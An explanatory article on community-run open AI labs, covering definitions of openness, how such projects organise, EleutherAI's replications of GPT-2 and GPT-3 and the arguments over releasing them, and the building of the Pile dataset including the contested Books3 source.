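# Community-run open research labs for frontier AI: how they organise, replicate and release

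## What a community-run open lab is, and what "open" covers

A community-run open lab is a research group, led by volunteers or a non-profit, that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models and lets outsiders take part in the work or check it. Most of these groups build large language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions or write code. The best known include EleutherAI, which started out trying to recreate OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3; BigScience, a workshop of more than a thousand volunteers; the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit; and Marin, a project that trains its models in public view.

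A closed lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that sells access to its strongest models and keeps their weights, data and methods private. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. A closed lab's customers instead send text to the company's servers and receive text back.

Pause advocates are people and groups who want to stop or slow the training of more capable AI systems, usually by law or treaty. They doubt that anyone should be training the next model yet, whereas open and closed labs disagree about who should be able to inspect and use a model once it exists.

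It is not always clear which labs count as open, because companies also release models for download. Meta develops its Llama models internally and then offers the weights for download. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI released two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The word "open" therefore tells a reader little about a lab unless they know what the lab has that it could publish.

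### From raw text to a released model

To build a language model, developers first gather text, much of it from public collections such as Common Crawl (an archive of web pages). They then filter the text and split it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

Pretraining comes next. The model predicts each next token in the text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions were. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that developers can resume the run after a crash and researchers can later study how the model changed as it learned. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

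Pretraining is also where most of the computing goes. Researchers estimate its size with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make it up, mostly its weights. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 25 years, and a thousand of them working together without loss would need about nine days. This method ignores the arithmetic used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with longer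 passages. It also covers only one successful run, and excludes trial runs, failures and post-training.

The word "active" matters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of their layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, takes about as much computation per token to train as an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model, and a twentieth of what an ordinary 400-billion-parameter model would take. The computers still have to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the size of the training effort.

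Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Linåker and his co-authors list the usual methods: further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and filters or guardrails against harmful output. Labs usually release the model by uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face Hub, where developers share models and datasets. Other people then adapt the model to a particular language or trade, compress it to run on smaller machines, or train smaller models on its outputs (distillation).

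### Open weights, full openness and open development

After these steps, a lab has datasets, several kinds of code, a series of checkpoints, final weights, test results and notes. Labs vary widely in how much of this they release.

An open-weight model has weights that outsiders can download, whether or not the developer shares the training data and code. Publishing models this way is now common. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* cites a catalogue dated 2 November 2026 in which 131 of the 255 language models with a classification had open weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 describes its own releases this way in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), and adds evaluations and documentation.

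The extra material makes some research much easier. Linåker and colleagues cite "glitch tokens", odd character sequences that make a model fail in repeatable ways. Land and Bartolo traced these failures at least partly to tokens that rarely appeared in the training data. Anyone with the weights can observe the failures, but the explanation is far easier to verify when the training text is public. An Ai2 developer told the interviewers that the finding had led to improvements in the institute's later models.

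In open development, a lab publishes its plans, code, failures and training curves while the work is under way. Marin does this, with changes proposed and reviewed on the code-sharing site GitHub. A lab can also work in private and release everything on launch day. According to Linåker and colleagues, most open projects develop first and release afterwards.

Some disclosures fit none of these terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described GRPO, a reinforcement-learning technique for teaching models to reason, clearly enough that other developers could easily adopt it, but left its dataset obscure. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) uses the case to show that a published method can spread even when the rest of the recipe stays private.

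### Two standards

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) breaks a model release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level and covers the final weights, architecture and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training and testing. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints. According to *MOT*, a presentation of the framework (Le Hors, 2026), a Class III release lets a user build a product or fine-tune the model, but only Class I lets a user audit the model end to end or reproduce a similar one.

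The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, set a single threshold for AI systems in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, released in October 2024. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

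The comparison below follows the framework and a checklist from the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The OSI threshold does not match any of the three classes.

| Product | Model Openness Framework | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | Class III and above | Required |
| Evaluation results, model card | Class III and above | Optional |
| Training and inference code | Class II and above | Required |
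| Evaluation code and data | Class II and above | Optional |
| Code that prepares the training data | Class I | Required |
| Training datasets | Class I | Detailed description required |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Class I | Optional |

Under both standards, a generous release can still fail because of its licence. White and colleagues count EleutherAI's GPT-J as open because it has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but not BigScience's BLOOM, whose RAIL licence allows free use except for a list of harmful uses. Meta's Llama fails more clearly, since its licence restricts commercial use in applications with more than 700 million users and Meta withholds the training data. A developer at Ant Group in China told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for the Llama licence because his identity placed him in mainland China.

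### Must the training data be public?

The most contested choice in the OSI definition was to require information about the training data rather than the data itself. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative argues that training data is not equivalent to source code. Programmers need source code to change software, but people who want to change a trained model usually start from its weights and training code. The OSI also cites legal limits. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, rules that permit training on copyrighted text often do not permit sharing it, and the definition of public domain varies by country. In the OSI's view, requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

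Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, replied in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public cannot reproduce a system whose training sets stay hidden, and that the OSI had bent its definition to fit systems already on the market. He was less certain about the remedy. He called freely licensed public data the ideal but conceded that some compromise might be acceptable. He thought finding one would take at least a decade, and that the OSI should have published recommendations in the meantime. A contributor to the mailing list of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, argued more bluntly that there can be no trust without the data (2024).

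The two sides partly have different uses in mind. The OSI's argument is strongest for modification, since people adapt models every day without seeing the original corpus, and much weaker for replication. A team working from a description of the data can assemble a similar dataset but not the same one, and if its model comes out worse, it can't tell whether the data or the training was at fault.

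The OSI's own position is not entirely settled either. The definition requires a developer to describe all the data and list where others can obtain the public parts, but Clubic reads it as not requiring the developer to publish the dataset itself. In its answers to questions, the OSI goes further and says that data others may legally copy and reshare "must be shared". The fear that the category would be empty has also weakened. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) cites Ai2's Olmo models as trained entirely on open datasets, though that does not help medical AI.

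Others have moved away from a single threshold for openness. Meta's spokeswoman Faith Eischen said in 2024 that there is no one definition of open source AI, as InfoCom's *OSI* (2024) reports. Meta has an obvious interest in that view, but others share it. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* presents openness as a gradient, assessed component by component. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that in June 2026 the G7's digital ministers rejected a binary split between open and closed. The *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from the industry body OpenUK, concluded that the OSI definition "did not gain support". A list of what a particular lab has published is more useful for judging it than the label "open".

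### How the projects organise

Such lists leave out how people work together to make a model. Linåker and colleagues studied this by interviewing 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes each. They found five organisational models.

| Organisational model | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led | One company, sometimes with chosen partners | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) |
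| Single research institute | The institute, with funders and partners exerting some influence | Olmo (Ai2), SEA-LION (AI Singapore) |
| Several research institutes | The partners, under a joint agreement | OpenGPT-X (ten German organisations) |
| Grassroots with a non-profit sponsor | A core group at or close to the non-profit | Pythia (EleutherAI), Bielik (SpeakLeash) |
| Grassroots with a company sponsor | Volunteer working groups, with the company holding the last word | BLOOM (BigScience) |

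The categories overlap a little. The researchers put Aya, a multilingual project run by Cohere's non-profit arm, under non-profits in their results and under companies in their discussion. BigScience is also a borderline case of a community-run lab, because volunteers staffed its working groups but Hugging Face kept final authority.

Collaboration covers six areas: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power, and non-technical work such as documentation and looking after the community. How many people can join in depends on the area. Model training requires rare skills and access to a supercomputer, and its parts are so interdependent that a newcomer can't easily work on one separately. But a native speaker can contribute to a test set for an under-represented language without working on anything else.

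The main finding is that participation is narrow before release and wide after it. Interviewees described selected partnerships during pretraining, such as the National Library of Norway working with Hugging Face to move training code from one software framework to another. Post-training was surprisingly closed. Hugging Face, for instance, showed an intermediate checkpoint of SmolLM to a few start-ups for comment. Once a model or dataset is released, outside developers use it. Within three months of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence releasing a post-training dataset, they had used it on more than 130 models. The Indonesian company GoTo used SEA-LION to build a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese.

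Even grassroots projects partly follow the pattern. The Polish SpeakLeash Foundation has about 3,500 passive and 100 active members on the chat platform Discord. Members built data-collection tools and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic language, but the founders make the critical decisions about training Bielik, and a small internal team does most of the training. One of its developers said it would be "very unoptimized to have like 300 people involved in it". Participation after release is wide but often shallow, and many participants are users more than co-developers. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face Hub drew 99% of downloads, and that users crowded around each new model and soon moved on.

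These findings rest on a small, deliberately chosen sample. The researchers started with the most downloaded models on Hugging Face Hub, noticed that community-driven projects were missing, and added some they knew of. The sample therefore leans towards successful and visible projects and provides little evidence about those that failed. The researchers interviewed only developers, who were recalling past work and may have described it too favourably. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects. Marin, the case most likely to challenge the finding about narrow participation before release, emerged too late to be included.

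The interviews also contained almost nothing about safety, an absence the researchers call "striking". The researchers asked about collaboration, motives and governance, which may partly explain it.

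## EleutherAI and the replication of GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

The first public replications of large language models grew out of an argument about safety. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the others because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Several groups then built their own versions of what OpenAI had withheld. One of the builders, Connor Leahy, later co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to replicate GPT-3.

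### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. The 124-million-parameter model came out in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that larger models produce coherent text more reliably, which helps propagandists as much as other users, and that starting small let OpenAI study the risks of each version before deciding about the next. Meanwhile, four academic partners examined the larger models, either under a non-commercial agreement or through an interface that returned text without giving access to the weights.

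OpenAI was unsure about its plan to withhold the full GPT-2 model, writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an early response on the fast.ai website, quoted this admission and made a case for releasing the model.

The partners' results were mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples beforehand. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on the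 detector alone.

A comparison between model sizes tipped OpenAI towards releasing the largest GPT-2 model. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that readers' credibility scores out of ten rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the 774-million one, then only to 6.91 for the largest. The 774-million model was already public, so releasing the largest seemed to add little. OpenAI had also monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody writing the code for it. It acknowledged that this monitoring would miss governments and skilled criminals.

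A staged release delays access to a model only until someone else publishes an equivalent or the weights leak. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-size version. Solaiman and her co-authors accepted that secrecy could not work for long, because determined people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already described. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives Stable Diffusion as an example of a leak. Stability AI first offered the image generator through a hosted service in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later.

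### Two student replications

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Computing would have been the main expense, but Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud lent him a large cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for free. He used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about a week. In early June 2019 he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

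OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess at much of the training method, including how OpenAI had varied the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) and how it had fed documents to the model. He collected his own web pages. He also replaced OpenAI's optimiser, the procedure that applies the corrections, because the original needed more memory than his chips had.

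The guesses mattered. Leahy (2019, *Addendum*) compared the two models on three standard collections of text, with help from OpenAI. The scores appear to be perplexities, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
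| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Lower scores are better, so the replication had failed by a wide margin despite using at least as much hardware. Leahy thought his model was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. He admitted that he had carelessly let training and test data mix in his first evaluation.

By then Leahy had already decided to withhold the model. He published the reversal on 13 June, a week after his first long post on the subject, and Solaiman and her colleagues attribute it to his discussions with other researchers. The addendum gives two reasons for withholding even a weak model. Someone might use it to build a stronger one with less computing, and releasing it would undercut his new position. He believed he knew how to fix the model's faults and was "very tempted" to try, but stopped.

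Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite decision and released both their 1.5-billion-parameter model and the dataset they had built for it. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues after OpenAI's August release, argued that withholding a model protects the public only if the model is hard to copy. Two students with no experience in language modelling had just copied GPT-2, it argued, so many others could do the same. It added that publishing a model that generates text would help people detect generated text, because such models were then the best tools for doing so.

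Their model was much closer to the original, with similar perplexities on most of the datasets they tried. One likely reason is that they worked from the code and settings of Grover as well as OpenAI's paper. Ai2 and the University of Washington had developed Grover to generate and detect fake news, and had already trained it on a similar body of text. The replicators did not know how OpenAI had filtered its data, and their attempts to contact GPT-2's developers failed.

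The Brown group's argument is weaker on who could afford the hardware, however. Their project shows that the knowledge was easy to obtain, but they valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000, and they too got it from Google's research programme.

OpenAI kept to its schedule. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that the company released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November.

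### A laboratory on a chat server

GPT-3 posed the same problem on a larger scale, because OpenAI described the model in 2020 but kept its weights private. According to EleutherAI's website, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a Discord server that July for people who wanted to replicate it in the open. Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project. In *Year One* (2021), a jokey history of EleutherAI, its members admit that they hadn't expected to get very far but had nothing better to do during the pandemic.

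Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leading researchers, later told the US Senate that the founders believed withholding GPT-3 stifled research on what such models could do, where they failed and how they were biased. Most early members came from outside academic machine learning, and many were software engineers or hobbyists.

In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) described how the server worked after two years. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Some channels were for general discussion and others for coordinating particular projects. All but a few, used for administration and moderation, were open to everyone. Members rarely used video or voice calls, so newcomers could search a project's written record, including its failed experiments, and people in different time zones could work on it without meeting.

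An EleutherAI project usually began when a member read a new result or ran into a question during earlier work, then tried a few experiments alone. If others were interested, the member recruited volunteers, and once the group had a clear plan, it could ask for a share of EleutherAI's donated computers. The project might also get its own channel, where other people followed progress and sometimes helped fix problems. Finished projects with substantial EleutherAI involvement were announced to the whole server. Because no manager assigned work, members could start projects quickly, but it was hard to ensure that anyone finished them.

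The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, the group's largest model, shows how it assigned credit. The paper has 17 authors, with three lead authors first and the rest in alphabetical order. An appendix lists who worked on training infrastructure, the tokenizer, evaluation and other tasks. Black was lead developer, and Biderman was lead scientist and project manager. The appendix names only five people under training infrastructure, a group as small as those Linåker and colleagues found in later projects.

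Phang and colleagues acknowledged that volunteers stopped contributing, delivered work late or never delivered it, and that EleutherAI could not offer pay to keep them. Outsiders could also take an idea from a public channel and publish it first without credit, which was a particular worry when a company had the computing power to run the experiment sooner. Members tried to establish priority by writing up small findings on the blog and citing their own tweets, but this did not always work. They accepted these losses as a consequence of working in public.

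EleutherAI could debate whether to release a finished model, but it couldn't check every message for harmful information before people read it, so it relied on members to use their judgement.

EleutherAI members claimed that theirs was the only major laboratory working mainly in public view. They pointed out that BigScience coordinated its volunteers through an invitation-only Slack workspace, and that LAION, a group known for image datasets, had a second, private Discord server for much of its research. These are insiders' accounts, and they offer anecdotes rather than counts. For instance, the members report that people with little computing background became core contributors within weeks, but not how many tried and gave up.

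### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI aimed to replicate the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, according to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*. It released three generations of models but never reached that goal. All were trained on the Pile, a text dataset that members had assembled because OpenAI would not share its own.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Donated hardware | Training compute as a share of GPT-3's |
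|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion | Google TPUs | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Google TPUs | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google TPUs | 3.4% to 5.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs from CoreWeave | 18% |

The shares assume that training takes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹), or about 5.7 × 10²² operations, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3. For the smaller models, the lower figure assumes training on 300 billion tokens, as for GPT-3, and the upper figure assumes 472 billion, as for GPT-NeoX-20B.

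GPT-Neo was a learning exercise. To use the TPUs, members had to write their code in Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library they came to loathe. They finished the two models but left them on their hard drives for months, more interested in fixing the code than in publishing the models. Black did not claim in the release announcement that the models matched any version of GPT-3. The public response surprised the group, and users downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

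Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built GPT-J with new, simpler code while the rest of the group waited for GPUs. Wang announced that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and Curie, one of the models that OpenAI sold access to. This was the closest EleutherAI came to a like-for-like match with GPT-3, though the largest version of GPT-3 was about 26 times the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter one. OpenAI had never confirmed the sizes of the models it sold, so EleutherAI had to estimate Curie's size for the comparison.

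GPT-NeoX-20B depended on a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, which promised enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. Instead of paying, EleutherAI agreed to thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights and make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. By mid-2021 the group had code that could handle 175 billion parameters, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware.

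Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 12 servers with eight GPUs each. Each GPU sustained 117 trillion operations a second, so the run needed about 58 days of uninterrupted work, or closer to 78 if that speed counts the operations spent recalculating intermediate results to save memory. At the same rate, training GPT-3 would have taken the same machines 11 to 14 months.

The team could not test many settings at full size, so it interpolated between GPT-3's published values for the 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models. It warned that the results were almost certainly not the best choices for a different design and dataset. Two components in each layer were also supposed to share one normalisation step, which keeps numbers in a workable range, but a coding error gave each component its own. The team noticed too late to restart the run, though later small experiments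 suggested that the error made no difference.

The paper also misstates the learning rate. Its main text gives 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the configuration in the appendix gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times as much. The configuration is almost certainly correct, because it lists a final rate of 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the paper states that the rate fell to a tenth of its starting value. A team relying on the main text alone would have adjusted the model's weights in steps that were far too small. Leahy had faced this kind of problem with GPT-2, but this time anyone could check the configuration file.

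Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-3 and with FairSeq, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They tested GPT-3 only "zero-shot", with no worked examples in the prompt, and the other models both zero-shot and "five-shot", with five examples. Across 32 evaluations on language tasks, GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher than the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model on 22, lower on four and within the margin of error on six. A lead was to be expected because the FairSeq model was smaller. GPT-NeoX-20B did worst on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and the researchers could not explain why.

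GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B consistently beat the GPT-3 and FairSeq models on arithmetic. EleutherAI's researchers suspected that the Pile contained more equations than the other models' training data, and cited earlier work in which GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in its training data. They could not check whether the same was true of GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its data.

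The five-shot results looked more impressive. Five examples raised GPT-NeoX-20B's average score by about 0.060 and GPT-J's by 0.053, but the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model's by only 0.018. On a broad test of specialist knowledge, the authors reported a strong lead over GPT-3 with five examples and a much smaller one without examples. They copied GPT-3's five-shot scores from an earlier paper because running the tests through OpenAI's paid service would have cost too much. They also skipped coding tests, though they had designed parts of the model with code in mind.

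EleutherAI reproduced GPT-3's general design and roughly matched its performance at about 6 billion parameters. It did not reproduce the 175-billion-parameter model or its training data. Black and colleagues called the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison between EleutherAI's models and GPT-3. Similarly, several papers from other laboratories reported that removing duplicate text improved a model, but none came with trained models that outsiders could use to confirm it. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on duplicated text for more than one full pass without visible harm, which left open whether removing duplicates helps.

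### The argument for release

In 2021 EleutherAI published a short essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, explaining why it thought releasing such models was safe. The essay's argument is more conditional than its reputation as an open-source manifesto suggests. Leahy, who had withheld his own model two years earlier and later campaigned for limits on frontier AI, was among the main advocates of the essay's position.

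EleutherAI argued that some important safety research requires access to a large model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, cannot do this using only the text that a company's server returns. Some abilities, such as learning from a few examples in a prompt, become noticeable only in large models. And if dangerous future systems turn out to be scaled-up versions of current ones, researchers should start studying the current ones while they are still harmless.

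Much of this holds for models far smaller than GPT-3, and only the part about abilities that emerge with size requires larger ones. Black and colleagues listed seven papers that earlier public releases had made possible, including studies of how models memorise text and how to find and edit a fact inside a model. The public models of the time were all far smaller than GPT-3.

EleutherAI's claim that these models were harmless depended entirely on GPT-3. It reasoned that GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, so models of that scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". At best, this argument covers models no more capable than GPT-3. It is also weaker than it looks because OpenAI could cut off a customer's access to GPT-3, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. EleutherAI recognised the limit on scale and wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters,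 because no one could know what such a system might do. That is about 5,700 times GPT-3's size, and the essay gives no rule for deciding where in between to stop.

EleutherAI also estimated that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 had already been done when OpenAI published its paper, which revealed how simple the method was. Well-funded groups could now build their own models, and several had. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of users to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought there was little hope of keeping the technology from them. Leahy argued similarly in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3* that convincing machine-written text would get cheaper whatever EleutherAI did, so it might as well help academics study the models.

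This premise requires someone else to have gone first, even if the model is not weak, so it is available to replicators but not to laboratories at the frontier. The 99% figures are guesses. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a forum analysis, attempts a firmer estimate of how much OpenAI's secrecy slowed its imitators. It estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months. OPT-175B, Meta's own model of GPT-3's size, would have arrived only about two weeks sooner. The analysis also estimates that a lack of data and of the code to process it delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks.

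These estimates are one person's judgements, with wide margins of error, but they support EleutherAI's main point that secrecy barely slows a rich company. They give less support to its further claim that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". Secrecy slowed the volunteers about four times as much as it slowed Meta, and the volunteers stopped at 18% of GPT-3's training compute. That hardly matters if the people most likely to do harm are well funded, but if some of them are closer to EleutherAI's level, a public release gives them a model they could not easily have made.

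Finally, EleutherAI argued that delay would not protect public debate from machine-written propaganda. It said that troll farms and social media algorithms were already doing worse damage, and that society would have to develop defences, much as it had learned to live with Photoshop. It called restricted access "security through obscurity", a computer-security term for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

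The comparison with computer security was common in this debate, and OpenAI had used it too. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces "responsible disclosure", OpenAI's description of the staged GPT-2 release, to the practice of publishing software flaws in stages. But a software company can usually patch a flaw once it knows about it, while there is no comparable fix for readers who believe a false article. The Photoshop comparison assumes that the main danger is convincing fake content, which was a fair assumption for GPT-3 but would not be for a model that could break into computers.

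When GPT-NeoX-20B was ready, Black and colleagues again argued for research access. They also accused opponents of public release of a double standard, since these opponents wanted to keep large models from other people without giving them up themselves. They wrote that governments and corporations were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm, and they expected the model to contribute little to the race for more capable systems. They did not present the decision as a precedent, writing that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release."

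EleutherAI announced the model on 2 February 2022 and released the weights to the public a week later. It described the delay as a thank-you to the donors who provided its computers.

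## Open training data: The Pile, LAION-5B and their successors, 2020 to 2025

OpenAI kept GPT-3's training data private, so EleutherAI could not tell how much of the difference between its models and GPT-3 came from the data. Teams that train on the same public dataset avoid this problem. Outsiders can also search the dataset for test questions, private information or anything else that might explain how a model behaves.

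Copyright holders can search a public dataset for their work and demand that the host take it down. If they suspect a closed lab of using their work, they usually have to sue to find out. An open lab also takes an extra legal risk because it distributes the material as well as training on it. Keeping training data secret makes a claim harder to start, but it doesn't protect closed labs completely. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points to numerous lawsuits against developers of language models, with possible damages in the billions of dollars.

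### How EleutherAI built the Pile

EleutherAI released the Pile on 31 December 2020. Gao, Biderman and colleagues described it in *The Pile* (2021) as 825 GiB (about 886 billion bytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources. The largest source was a sample of web pages from Common Crawl. EleutherAI's members added medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and chat logs because they expected a varied dataset to give a model broader knowledge than web pages alone.

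They then decided how many times a model should read each source in one pass through the whole mixture. A source's share of the mixture is its size multiplied by its number of readings, divided by the total of 1,254 GiB. These are six of the 22:

| Source | Size (GiB) | Readings | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 227.1 | 1 | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 90.3 | 2 | 14.4% |
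| Books3 | 101.0 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 62.8 | 2 | 10.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 95.2 | 1 | 7.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 6.4 | 3 | 1.5% |

Members chose the weights mostly by judgement. They favoured small sources that would otherwise have had little influence and sources they considered high quality, especially academic writing.

Duplicates were a harder problem because comparing every document with every other would have taken several hundred thousand years. EleutherAI instead used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short fingerprint. Documents that share much of their text are likely to have similar fingerprints, so the program compares only those whose fingerprints partly match. It counted two documents as duplicates if they shared roughly half of their combined content, and found that 28% of OpenWebText2 and 26% of the web pages were duplicates.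 EleutherAI lacked the memory to run the check across the whole Pile, so it cleaned only these two sources, and the same text could still appear in several others.

To test the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text. One used the Pile, one used unfiltered Common Crawl and one used CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. On held-out text from the Pile, the Pile model scored 0.94, the unfiltered Common Crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33, though this test favours the model trained on the same kinds of text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the Pile and CC-100 models were almost equal, with 50.1% and 49.7% correct. The Pile seems to have helped most with specialist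 material such as code and academic papers, which web pages cover poorly.

### Books3

Shawn Presser, one of the Pile's developers, made Books3 from a copy of Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated ebooks. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) reports 196,640 documents in Books3. EleutherAI wanted books because a model trained on long texts can learn to follow a story or argument over many pages.

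EleutherAI was open about where the books came from. Gao and colleagues graded every source on whether the data was public, whether its collection respected the host's terms of service and whether the authors had consented. EleutherAI included five sources that met only the first condition, among them the pirated books in Books3 and a set of YouTube subtitles it had collected itself. The group preferred to document troubling material and let users decide what to leave out, but it did exclude the US Congressional Record, for instance, because it found a large amount of extremely racist material there. EleutherAI researchers later experimented with filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data.

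The paper defended this as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It argued that the project was non-commercial, that training data serves a different purpose from a book on sale, and that models need whole books to learn long-range patterns. It also argued that including the five sources did little extra harm because they were already widely available.

The fair-use argument is stronger for training a model than for publishing the dataset. A court might accept that a model transforms the books it learns from, but anyone who downloaded Books3 received the books themselves as plain text. US courts also consider the effect on the market for the original, not just whether the copier makes money. Gao and colleagues recognised that distributing other people's work might itself break copyright law, and complained that the field rarely discussed this.

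In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got Books3 taken offline with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright holders demand the removal of infringing copies. By 2024 the Pile had also disappeared from its original site, though copies still circulated on file-sharing services. Three authors then sued Anthropic for training on pirated books. The Pile's removal also made replication harder, because a team that wants to repeat the training of GPT-NeoX-20B exactly now needs data that the Pile's publisher no longer offers.

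### LAION-5B: captions and links instead of pictures

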